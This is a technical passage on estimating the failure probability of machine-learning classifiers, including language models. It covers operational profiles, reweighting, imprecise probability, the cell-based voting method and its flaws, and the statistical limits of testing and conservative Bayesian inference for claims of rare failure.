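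Before a product has any users, assessors have to build a profile from other sources. Dong and colleagues suggest taking data from earlier applications, having experts adjust them to the new one, and adding images from simulators or generative models. Zhao and colleagues expect that learning a profile quickly will require realistic simulation and altered versions of existing images.

A simulator can produce any number of images of snowy road signs, but an assessor needs another source to estimate how often a car will meet one, perhaps weather records or people who know the route. An expert can reasonably estimate the shares of a few broad conditions, such as snow, fog and darkness, but not the weights of 62,500 small cells. A generative model trained only on the old dataset may reproduce the gaps in that dataset.

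Dong and colleagues accept simulation only if developers can justify its realism, it covers enough scenarios, and at least some tests take place in the real world. They propose remedies for a mismatched profile but did not test how well any of them works.

### Reweighting the tests

Once the assessor knows what share of use each group makes up, they can reweight the existing test results to remove the error caused by the wrong mix. This works only if the failure rate within each group is the same in the test data as in use. For example, fog in the test data must be as difficult for the classifier as the fog that the vehicle will encounter.

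Reweighting makes the estimate less precise when the test data contains too few images from a difficult group. If the assessor in the four-cell example has 10,000 labelled images in the old proportions, only 500 of them belong to cell D, which now determines most of the result. The reweighted estimate is correct on average, with a standard error of 0.0037. A fresh sample of 10,000 images from the new environment would reduce the standard error to 0.0021. Matching that precision by reweighting would take about three times as many images in the old proportions (own calculation). Reweighting cannot account for a group that has no test images.

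#### What if no test fails?

Reweighting also doesn't help if the classifier made no mistakes, since the estimate is zero whatever the weights. An assessor then needs an upper bound that takes the mismatch into account. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) provide a confidence bound for on-demand systems in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. They note that the number of tests in each class of demand should ideally be proportional to how often the class occurs, and their bound applies when the test profile differs from the operational profile.

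A simple bound of this kind shows the effect (own calculation). If a classifier passes 30,000 tests drawn from the right profile, the 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is about 3/30,000, or 0.0001. Now suppose that the tests followed the old weights in the four-cell example and the new weights apply in use. In the worst case, all the failures are in cell D, which received only 1,500 tests. Its failure probability could then be as high as 3/1,500, or 0.002, and at a weight of 0.20 it would contribute 0.0004 to $\lambda$. In general, if the $n$ tests follow the weights $p_i$ and use follows $q_i$, the bound is

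$$\lambda \;\le\; \frac{3}{n}\,\max_i \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The bound depends on the most under-tested cell, however small the other differences are. In this case, the bound is easy to restore. It returns to 0.0001 if the classifier passes another 1,500 tests in cell C and 4,500 in cell D. But a condition that nobody tested has a $p_i$ of zero, so the bound increases by that condition's whole share of use.

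### Noticing when use changes

A profile that was accurate at launch can go out of date. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously updating the estimated density as new data arrives, and combining this with *change-point detection*, a statistical method for spotting when the data's distribution changes. Zhao proposes giving each profile a date, a list of known gaps, and rules for when to update it. Light monitoring would continue between full assessments.

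Large changes are easy to notice. If cell D's share rises from 5% to 20%, the next 100 inputs will contain about 20 from cell D instead of 5. Changes in the rare conditions that matter for strict claims are much harder to notice. If a condition's share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the monitor will count about 20 cases in 10,000 inputs instead of about 10. An alarm set to go off at 20 cases would catch the doubling only about half the time and would give a false alarm in about 0.3% of batches without a change (own calculation). If the classifier always fails in that condition, the doubling will have caused about ten extra mistakes by the end of the batch.

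Monitoring can therefore limit how long a false claim stands, but it can't guarantee that the claim is true now.

### Replacing one profile with a set

When the weights are uncertain, an assessor can calculate $\lambda$ for each profile in a plausible set, called an *imprecise profile*, and report the lowest and highest results. Zhao recommends using sets or intervals when nobody can justify exact frequencies.

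Suppose experts give a range for each weight in the four-cell example: 0.50 to 0.70 for cell A, 0.20 to 0.30 for B, 0.05 to 0.15 for C and 0.03 to 0.08 for D. To find the highest possible $\lambda$, the assessor starts with every weight at its minimum. These add up to 0.78. The assessor then gives as much of the remaining 0.22 as possible to cell D, then to C, and the rest to B. The weights become 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08, which gives a $\lambda$ of 0.0206. Filling the safest cells first gives the lowest possible $\lambda$, 0.0086 (own calculation).

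#### The imprecise Dirichlet model

If there is a log, the *imprecise Dirichlet model* derives the ranges from its counts. A *Dirichlet distribution* is a common way to express a belief about a set of shares that add up to 1. It has the same effect as adding $s$ imaginary requests to the log, divided among the groups according to what the assessor believed beforehand. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged requests belong to group $k$ and the assessor expected a share $t_k$, the estimated weight is

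$$\frac{m_k + s\,t_k}{M + s}$$

An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to choose every $t_k$, but the imprecise model fixes only $s$ and allows every possible division of the imaginary requests. Setting $t_k$ to 0 and then to 1 gives the lower and upper ends of the interval that Tunctürk and colleagues propose for each weight.

For $\lambda$ as a whole, the extremes occur when all $s$ imaginary requests fall in the safest group or in the most failure-prone one. The width of the range is therefore

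$$\frac{s}{M+s}\,(\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min})$$

This is the earlier limit on the error, with $T = s/(M+s)$. With $s = 2$ and a log of 100 requests in the original proportions, $\lambda$ in the four-cell example lies between 0.0134 and 0.0173. With 10,000 requests, it lies between 0.01360 and 0.01364 (own calculation).

The model improves on plain counting by giving a group that never appears in the log an upper weight of $s/(M+s)$ instead of zero. After 10,000 requests, this weight is 0.0002. If the classifier always fails in the missing group, that group alone could contribute twice the total failure probability allowed by a claim of one in 10,000. Reducing the weight to a tenth of the claimed probability would take a log of about 200,000 requests.

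But like the intervals for single weights, these ranges leave out chance variation in the log. With 100 requests, this variation gives $\lambda$ a standard error of about 0.004, as large as the full width of the model's range. The ranges also narrow as the log grows, even if the whole log comes from last summer. The assessor has to widen them by judgement to account for uncertainty about how use will change.

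### Imprecise methods for language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call their method for language models HIP-LLM, where HIP stands for "hierarchical imprecise probability". "Imprecise" refers to the starting beliefs about failure rates. The usage weights are fixed numbers in the main formulas, although the method allows for distributions over them.

HIP-LLM assumes that a model's success rates in related sub-domains, such as two kinds of Python programming, scatter around a common average. Results in one sub-domain therefore influence the estimate for the other. The assessor gives ranges for the prior beliefs about this average and how closely the sub-domains cluster around it. The software then tries many combinations from these ranges, 160 per domain in most experiments, and reports the lowest and highest results.

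To see how much the profile matters, the group varied the mix of two reading tests, one with yes-or-no questions and one with multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on these tests, as mentioned in the first section, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90% and 84% correctly. The table applies the three mixes directly to these scores (own calculation).

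| Share of high-school questions | Wrong answers, GPT-4o | Wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

The same shift in use lowers GPT-4o's score by about 29 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 5. With only two groups, the limit derived earlier equals the exact drop, which is the share of use that moves (80%) multiplied by the gap between the model's scores on the two groups (35.7 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

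The paper reports GPT-4o's results inconsistently. GPT-4o's score of 55.2% on the high-school questions is the lowest of the four models tested, but it is ranked second in the description of the fitted curves. If the low score is a mistake, GPT-4o is much less sensitive to the mix than the table suggests.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they used illustrative profiles with weights proportional to the number of questions in each test. Reading questions received 85.1% of the weight and coding questions 14.9% because the reading tests are larger. They state that such weights are unsuitable for real deployments and that obtaining a profile remains a separate problem.

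They also ran a simulation with a known success rate of 0.586, comparing estimates based on the true profile, on a version with errors of 20%, and on the sizes of the datasets. In the larger of two runs, with 19,000 simulated answers, a standard Bayesian model without prior knowledge was off by 0.0068 with the true profile, 0.0027 with the distorted one and 0.0047 with the dataset sizes. The true profile did worst, but all three errors are small enough to be chance. The three profiles evidently led to such similar results that this run could not show the value of knowing the right one. (For HIP-LLM itself, two of the printed ranges of median estimates lie outside the 90% intervals beside them, so those rows must contain an error.)

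#### A system of several models

Tunctürk and colleagues build on HIP-LLM in their November 2026 study of voting language models. They describe the imprecise Dirichlet model but had no log to apply it to. They assume that 20% of substances are single-hazard. With that share fixed, the system's failure probability lies between 0.0357 and 0.0620, and this range comes entirely from uncertainty about the models.

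They then let the share vary from 5% to 35%, and the range widened to 0.0382, running from about 0.029 to 0.067 (own calculation). Uncertainty about use therefore added 0.0118, less than half of what uncertainty about the models added. They concluded that, for this interval, better evidence about the models would help more than better evidence about use.

That conclusion depends on an interval that the researchers chose by hand. If they had let the share vary from 0 to 100%, the failure probability would lie between 0.001 and 0.069. Uncertainty about use would then account for about 0.042 of that range, and a usage log would be the more valuable evidence (own calculation). The figures for the models are also uncertain because they come from only nine hand-picked substances, two of which have a single hazard statement.

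## Who decides the right label where there is no labelled data?

An assessor needs a true label for every cell, but people have labelled only the collected inputs. The Liverpool method extends those labels to nearby inputs by assuming r-separation. For the remaining cells, it uses the predictions of the classifier being assessed as the true labels.

### How far does one label reach?

Under r-separation, inputs with different true labels lie at least $2r$ apart, so all inputs in a cell with sides shorter than $2r$ have the same true label. One labelled point therefore determines the label of the whole cell.

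Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such a gap in four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table compares the smallest of these distances with the largest change to each pixel value that researchers usually allow in robustness tests, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column comes from a control experiment in which they assigned the labels at random.

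| Collection | Usual change | Smallest distance | Half of it ($r$) | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.000 |

In every collection, the smallest distance is at least three times the usual change. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, $r$ is only 1.5 to 3.7 times the usual change. Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues say that $r$ is normally 3 to 7 times as large, but that range describes $2r$. The balls in the 2022 image experiments extend about three times as far as the usual change.

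The figures for two of the collections exclude some images. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three Restricted ImageNet images are labelled both as a cat and as a dog. Yang and colleagues left these out, along with a few very noisy images. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance would be zero.

The random labels show how much of the gap comes simply from images being far apart. Randomly labelled photographs have no real separation between classes, yet an assessor who applied the same procedure to them would set $r$ at about 0.06 for CIFAR-10. True labels give a larger minimum distance, but the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label is almost the same, at 0.479 with true labels and 0.476 with random ones.

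### Why a sample overestimates the distance

The smallest distance in a sample can't be below the smallest distance among all the inputs that could occur, because the sample is a subset of them. If $S$ is the sample and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of all inputs that could occur, then

$$\hat r = \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{\substack{x,x' \in S\\ y \neq y'}} \lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\inf_{\substack{x,x' \in \mathcal{X}\\ y \neq y'}} \lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty = r$$

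With correct labels, the estimate is therefore either right or too high (own calculation). If it is too high, the cells will be too large, and some may contain two true labels. A wrong label can instead lower the estimate, as the SVHN duplicate would have done.

In the Siemens example, the true minimum distance between the red and green classes is probably zero, because they meet along a border. There would be a gap only if no inputs ever fell near the border, and it would have to be very thin, because there are collected points about 0.004 apart.

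The smallest distance measured in a finite sample will still be positive. If about 3,300 points are spread evenly over a unit square and a straight border divides the square in half, the smallest distance between points with different labels will typically be about 0.004. With ten times as many points, it will be about 0.0009 (own calculation). This distance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$ in two dimensions and $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ in $d$ dimensions. In 16 dimensions, ten times as much data would reduce it by only 24%, so an estimate that stays nearly constant as data accumulate is weak evidence of a real gap.

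Dong and colleagues propose re-estimating $r$ as labelled data arrive. When classes touch, this increases the share of cells without a label. With eight times as much data, the smallest distance in the square falls to a quarter, so the assessor needs 16 times as many cells and the average number of data points per cell halves.

### Do real classes have a gap between them?

Dong and colleagues believe that a positive $r$ exists for every real classification problem whose inputs have a physical meaning, and they treat its size as a measure of the problem's difficulty. A positive $r$ is plausible for frogs and trucks but harder to defend for handwritten digits, because a writer can gradually close the top of a 4 until it becomes a 9. If people write all the shapes in between, no minimum distance separates the 4s from the 9s, and some shapes have no agreed label.

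Later studies give mixed support. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images from different classes of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, are typically a non-zero distance apart under several measures. But any two different images are a non-zero distance apart, so this result doesn't show whether the distance is larger than a cell, which is what matters.

*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found that in five of 13 datasets, some examples have very similar features but different labels. The researchers had to remove between 3% and 32% of the examples in those five to separate the classes. Medical records can have the same problem. Two patients with identical recorded values may need different treatment, so even a very small cell is not guaranteed to have a single true label.

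Cells with two true labels have little effect on the weighted sum if their total weight is small. It may well be small for curated photographs. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was within 0.22 of a training image with a different label, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar photographs would be that close (own calculation). However, Yang and colleagues themselves warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

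The exceptions matter more in the Siemens square, where a border of length 1 passes through roughly 250 to 350 cells. Even if each of these cells gets the label that covers most of it, about 0.001 of all inputs will have the wrong label, assuming inputs are evenly spread (own calculation). That is as large as the failure probability that Siemens suggested might be acceptable.

### What lies inside a ball around an image?

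Even if real images are well separated, an altered image inside a ball may have a different true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to change the digit that people see in 100 MNIST test images. They counted a success if at least about 70% of the people asked agreed on a new digit. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the radius that Dong and colleagues used, an automated method succeeded for 21% of the images and manual editing for 26%. With changes of up to 0.4, the success rates were 37% and 88%.

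This matters most for formal proofs. The same study tested a classifier that had been proven, for 87% of test images, to keep giving the original image's correct label under any change of up to 0.4. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the manually altered ones. If the correct label changes within a ball, a proof that the output stays the same there also proves that the classifier is wrong in part of the ball.

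Smaller changes can have the same effect on colour photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small test with people that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about a third of the radius that Dong and colleagues used.

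Both studies searched for such images deliberately. Uniform noise would almost never produce them, so the images have little effect on a failure probability measured by random sampling.

A more basic limitation is that the balls contain almost no real photographs besides those they were built from. The random-label experiment shows this indirectly. With ten random labels, the training image nearest to a test image has a different label about nine times out of ten, so the distance to the nearest differently labelled image is roughly the distance to the nearest image of any kind. For CIFAR-10 test images, this distance averaged 0.475 and was never below 0.098, so a ball of radius 0.1 will hardly ever contain a new photograph (own calculation). For images, r-separation therefore provides labels for noisy copies of old photographs but not for the new ones the classifier will receive in use.

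### Labelled, empty and mixed cells

In the low-dimensional version of the method, Dong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cell.

| Cell | Collected points in it | Label used | Likely error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ("normal") | One or more, all with the same label | The label of those points | Too high if people mislabelled the points |
| Empty | None | The classifier's most common output in the cell | Too low if that output is wrong |
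| Mixed ("cross-boundary") | Points with different labels | None; the failure probability is set to 1 | Too high |

A human mistake in a labelled cell affects every sample the assessor takes there. If the only labelled point in a cell has the wrong label and the classifier is right throughout the cell, all 1,000 random samples will count as failures because they all depend on that one human judgement. Zhao warns that oracle errors can create false precision, and copying labels makes this worse. If 0.1% of labelled cells, by weight, have the wrong label, they alone can add about 0.001 to the estimate.

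The rule for mixed cells is cautious, but it has no effect at first because, in all three sets of artificial points, the group made the cells too small to contain existing data with different labels. Mixed cells can appear only when new labelled data arrive.

Most cells are empty, and Dong and colleagues expect most of the empty ones to stay empty. For images this is partly harmless, because almost all possible cells contain pictures that no camera would take. But an input could fall in any cell of the Siemens square.

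### Why voting hides failures

Suppose an empty cell has a single true label $y$, and let $v_k$ be the share of random points in it to which the classifier gives label $k$. The true failure rate is $1-v_y$. Voting treats the most common output as correct, so the measured rate is

$$1-\max_k v_k \;\le\; 1-v_y$$

because the largest share is at least as large as the share for $y$. Voting can therefore never overestimate the failure rate in a cell with one true label (own calculation). If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the measured rate is 0 and the true rate is 1. Taking more samples doesn't help, since they would all confirm the wrong label.

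The method relies on the assumption that the classifier is more accurate than random guessing in every cell. With two labels, it must be right more than half the time, so the correct label wins the vote if the sample is large enough. With ten labels, it only has to be right more than 10% of the time. A classifier that is right on 20% of a cell's inputs and gives the same wrong label to the other 80% meets this condition, but the wrong label wins the vote, and the measured failure rate is 0.2 instead of 0.8. The correct label is guaranteed to win in a large enough sample only if the classifier's accuracy in the cell is above 50%.

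The assumption also becomes more demanding as cells get smaller. In a very small cell, the classifier nearly always gives one answer throughout, so it is better than random there only if that answer is right. Shrinking the cells makes each one more likely to have a single true label, but assuming the classifier is better than random in every cell then amounts to assuming it never fails.

#### A border in the wrong place

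A simple case shows how large the error can be (own calculation). Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, the true border is a vertical line, and the classifier has learned a parallel line 0.02 to the right of it. The classifier mislabels the whole strip between the lines, so $\lambda$ is 0.02. The strip is about five cells wide.

If all the cells are empty, voting accepts the classifier's answers in the strip and finds no failures there. The answers disagree only in the 250 or so cells that the classifier's border crosses. At most half of the points in each can be in the minority, so the estimate is at most 250 × 0.5 × 0.000016 = 0.002, a tenth of the true value. Moving the classifier's border further from the true one would increase $\lambda$ but not this limit. A perfect classifier could get the same estimate, because voting counts correct minority answers as failures in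 cells that the true border crosses.

On average, a border of length 1 adds about 0.001 to the unweighted cell average in this way. A border of length 3 would be enough to produce the published figure of 0.0030 for the Siemens example, even if it were in the wrong place.

#### Could this explain the gap on the artificial points?

In the Siemens example, the test error and the estimate of $\lambda$ differ by 0.0131, the combined weight of about 820 average cells, or 1.3% of the square. If the classifier was wrong throughout that many empty cells, voting would explain the whole difference. The corresponding numbers are about 4,500 of 62,500 cells for DS-1 and 660 of 250,000 for DS-2 (own calculation).

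Voting is a likely cause, since the gap is largest where labelled points are sparsest. To check this, the group could compare the true label of each test point in an empty cell with the cell's voted label. If voting is the cause, wrong votes should affect about 1.3% of all the Siemens test points. If they affect far fewer, something else must explain the gap, perhaps the training labels or a test set that doesn't match the fitted profile.

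### Can anything else supply the missing labels?

Dong and colleagues defend voting by arguing that the classifier performs fairly well overall, so mistakes in an empty cell should be relatively rare. But voting also depends on how the mistakes are distributed, which overall performance doesn't show. If a classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on 1% of the inputs in every cell, voting works well, but if it is wrong on every input in 1% of the cells, voting finds none of the mistakes.

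The argument is also close to circular. For two labels, let $m_i$ be the share of minority outputs in cell $i$ and $q_i$ the assessor's probability that the vote is wrong. The expected failure probability is

$$E[\lambda_i] = (1-q_i)\,m_i + q_i\,(1-m_i)$$

In cells where the classifier always gives the same answer, $m_i$ is 0 and the expected failure probability is $q_i$. To know how far to trust the vote, the assessor must already know how often the classifier is wrong in those cells, which is what the assessment was meant to estimate.

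A label from outside the classifier, such as the label of the nearest collected point, would avoid this. Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are $r$-separated, assigning each input to the nearest class is correct everywhere within $r$ of any real input. But the proof requires knowing every input that each class could contain, so a finite sample does not guarantee correct labels. In CIFAR-10, the average distances for true and random labels are nearly equal, which suggests that the nearest photograph is also a poor guide.

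Another machine-learning model could label the cells, but its errors may be as hard to detect as the classifier's. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of studies that use language models to check software outputs, warns that an oracle based only on the model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign. Comparing the second model's labels with the classifier's exposes the classifier's mistakes only where the two disagree.

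Dong and colleagues admit that their assumption is strong if there are "failure regions" where the classifier does worse than random guessing. They propose finding a way to detect these regions or paying people to label more data. The regions are hard to detect because, without labels, a cell where the classifier is always wrong looks the same as one where it is always right. Disagreement between predictions within a cell shows that the classifier's border crosses it, but in the example above the failures lie mostly beside that border. Distance from the nearest labelled point may be a better guide, since a classifier that fits its training data well makes its mistakes elsewhere.

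People can also label cells without knowing which ones are suspect. If 820 of the 62,500 Siemens cells have the wrong label, a random check of 300 cells would find about four of them (own calculation). That would be enough to show that the estimate of 0.0049 is much too low. But the evidence would then come from the 300 human labels, much as if the assessor had labelled a random sample of operational inputs from the start.

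## How much evidence does a claim of rare failure need?

Labelling a few hundred random inputs can reveal a failure probability of about 1%. Safety claims usually concern much rarer failures, which take far more evidence to rule out.

### Where the target comes from

An assessor derives the target for a classifier from an accident that the whole system must avoid. For their underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues began with a *hazard and operability study*, in which experts examine each part of the system and ask what would happen if, for example, a value arrived too late or was wrong. In one chain of events, a misclassified object led to the vehicle coming too close to the equipment it was inspecting. A *fault tree* then shows which combinations of component failures cause the accident, so engineers can divide the accident's tolerable probability among the components. Misclassifications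 that lead to no hazard do not count towards the target.

The target for a single image can be much looser than the system's target. In Pai's "No Entry" sign example, the network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. If misses are independent, a network that misses the sign in 10% of images will fail to confirm it about 5 times in 100,000 (own calculation), well within the allowance of 2 in 10,000. Pai therefore sets the limit for a single image at 0.1.

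The target is much stricter where any single error can be catastrophic. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second. If its failure probability over a ten-hour flight must stay below one in a billion, its failure probability per input must stay below about 3 in $10^{15}$.

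Such requirements are not necessarily excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By contrast, under British nuclear guidelines of the time, designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to provide the remaining protection.

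### Testing without a failure

The simplest evidence for a low failure probability is a long run of *clean* demands, meaning inputs that the classifier labels correctly. If the failure probability is $p$, the probability of $n$ clean demands in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, this must be at most 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

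The table applies this rule and adds the time that people would need to label the inputs, at five seconds each (own calculation).

| Claimed failure probability | Clean demands needed | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 42 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4,200 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.2 million hours |

One person could label enough images in about a week to support a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000. Labeling enough to support a claim of one in a billion would take about 2,600 years of full-time work.

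The rule requires independent demands drawn from the right operational profile. Salako and Zhao warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic.

A classifier's true failure probability must also be much lower than the claimed one for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure probability of one in 30,000, it would complete 30,000 demands without a failure only about 37% of the time. For a 90% chance, it would need a failure probability of about one in 285,000. An assessor can make passing more likely by planning from the start to allow one failure, but the test then needs about 47,400 demands (own calculation).

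The 95% means that a classifier that violates the claim would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

### Why the strictest claims are out of reach

Littlewood and Strigini and Butler and Finelli both argued in 1993 that testing cannot support the strictest claims. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

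$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

An observer who has seen a program run without failure for some time can give only even odds that it will run for as long again. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait for one failure of a system that just meets the target failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. The expected time is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once.

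Finding and repairing faults does not remove the need for long testing. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can restore confidence. The same is true of retraining a neural network, since it can change the network's answer to any input.

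A system that seldom receives an input is an exception, because it may need few tests for each hour of use. Butler and Finelli estimate that testers could expect the first failure after 1.3 years if the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. Classifiers usually run quickly, so computing time is seldom the main obstacle. Obtaining enough independent, correctly labelled images from real use is harder.

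#### Adding other kinds of evidence

One reply is that assessors always start with some evidence, such as the developers' good record or a proof that part of the design is correct. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps, but argue that it adds little at the strictest reliability levels.

Suppose a development method has produced $n$ products and all of them met their targets. An observer who began with no opinion about the method should expect the next product to meet its target with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product falls short. The calculation also assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed measure of similarity.

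Proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the product, which may differ from its real behavior. Having several teams write separate versions of a program helps less than one might hope, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining all these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them does, but often the claim is still too weak.

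Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the lowest failure probability anyone can claim depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. They rejected a common reading of their earlier article, that no one can claim a probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000. For instance, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the remaining doubt was more about the simulation and the oracle. If an oracle misses half of all failures, 30,000 apparently failure-free demands support a claim of only one in 5,000 (own calculation).

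They also observed that good development practice is evidence that a program has no faults, but little evidence of how often a faulty program fails. Such evidence is of little use for an image classifier, which almost certainly makes some mistakes.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to combine earlier evidence with test results. They express their initial belief about the failure probability as a distribution, called the *prior*, and update it with the results. But most cannot justify a complete distribution. They may be able to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000, but many priors are consistent with that statement.

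*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give after the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relates it to robust Bayesian analysis, the study of how much a result depends on the prior.

Suppose the assessor has prior confidence $a$ that $\lambda \le p_0$ and wants to claim that $\lambda \le b$, where $b$ is larger than $p_0$. After $n$ clean demands, the *worst-case prior* has only two possible values of $\lambda$:

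- It places probability $a$ exactly at $p_0$. Of all the values that fit the assessor's belief, this one makes a clean run least likely, so the test supports it least.
- It places the remaining $1-a$ just above $b$. Of all the values that violate the claim, this one makes a clean run most likely, so the test has the most difficulty ruling it out.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence in the claim:

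$$\frac{a(1-p_0)^n}{a(1-p_0)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

Setting this equal to the required confidence $c$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-c)}\right) \Big/ \ln\!\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-b}\right)$$

#### A worked example

Let the claim be one in 10,000, the required confidence 95% and $p_0$ one in 100,000. With 90% prior confidence, the first logarithm is 0.747 and the second is 0.00009, so the assessor needs about 8,300 clean demands. A classifier with a failure probability of $p_0$ would produce such a run 92% of the time, and one with a failure probability of $b$ would do so 44% of the time. The worst-case confidence is therefore

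$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.92}{0.9 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.44} = 0.95$$

The table shows how the requirement depends on the prior confidence (own calculation).

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean demands for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The simple testing rule requires 30,000 clean demands. The prior belief reduces that number only if the assessor's confidence is above about 56%.

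The belief must also be stricter than the claim. If the claim is that $\lambda$ is at most one in 10,000, and the assessor is 90% confident only of that same bound, the two values in the worst-case prior are practically the same. A test without failures cannot distinguish between them, so the worst-case confidence stays at 90% however long the test runs. If the belief concerns a looser bound, such as one in 1,000, the worst-case prior can place all its probability above the claimed limit, and the worst-case confidence is zero.

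A team including Zhao and Salako applied the method to road tests of self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Where fatalities had occurred, the method required many more miles than a classical analysis. The team argued that this was justified because an ordinary prior can contain unintended optimistic assumptions. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended the approach to a more practical quantity, the lowest probability that the software will complete a given period of future operation without failing.

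### Can robustness evidence justify the prior confidence?

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues proposed that robustness verification could supply the initial belief. The 2021 paper on the cell-based method describes its estimate as the prior knowledge that the group's earlier work on self-driving cars required but did not provide. If the proposal worked, computation could replace about 21,700 of the 30,000 labelled demands in the example.

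The published estimates of $\lambda$ are far too high to justify 90% confidence that it is at most 0.00001. In the 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues report values from about 0.005 to 0.23. The lowest value in the 2022 paper is 0.00018, for the adversarially trained MNIST classifier, and even that is probably an underestimate because of the double weighting by density.

A better classifier might get a low enough estimate, but the method would also have to measure such low values correctly. An average cell in the Siemens square has a weight of 0.000016. If the method mislabels one such cell and the classifier fails throughout it, that cell alone pushes $\lambda$ above one in 100,000 (own calculation). Leaving out conditions of use can have the same effect. The group's published upper bound doesn't account for either error.

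#### What would make 90% a reasonable figure?

The most direct support for a claim of rare failure would be a record of earlier predictions. Suppose the cell-based method had been used to predict a failure probability of at most one in 100,000 for each of eight classifiers, and later use had confirmed every prediction. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that record would justify 90% confidence in the next prediction.

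Building such a record would take about 2.4 million clean demands, because confirming each of the eight predictions with 95% confidence would take about 300,000. The record would save the assessor about 21,700 demands on each later classifier, so about 110 later classifiers would be needed to offset the demands used to build it (own calculation). They would all have to be similar enough to the first eight for the record to apply.

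Without a record, the figure depends on expert judgement. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad list robustness analyses, independent tests, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems as sources for this judgement. They recommend using formal methods for questioning experts, and repeating the calculation with other values if more than one is defensible.

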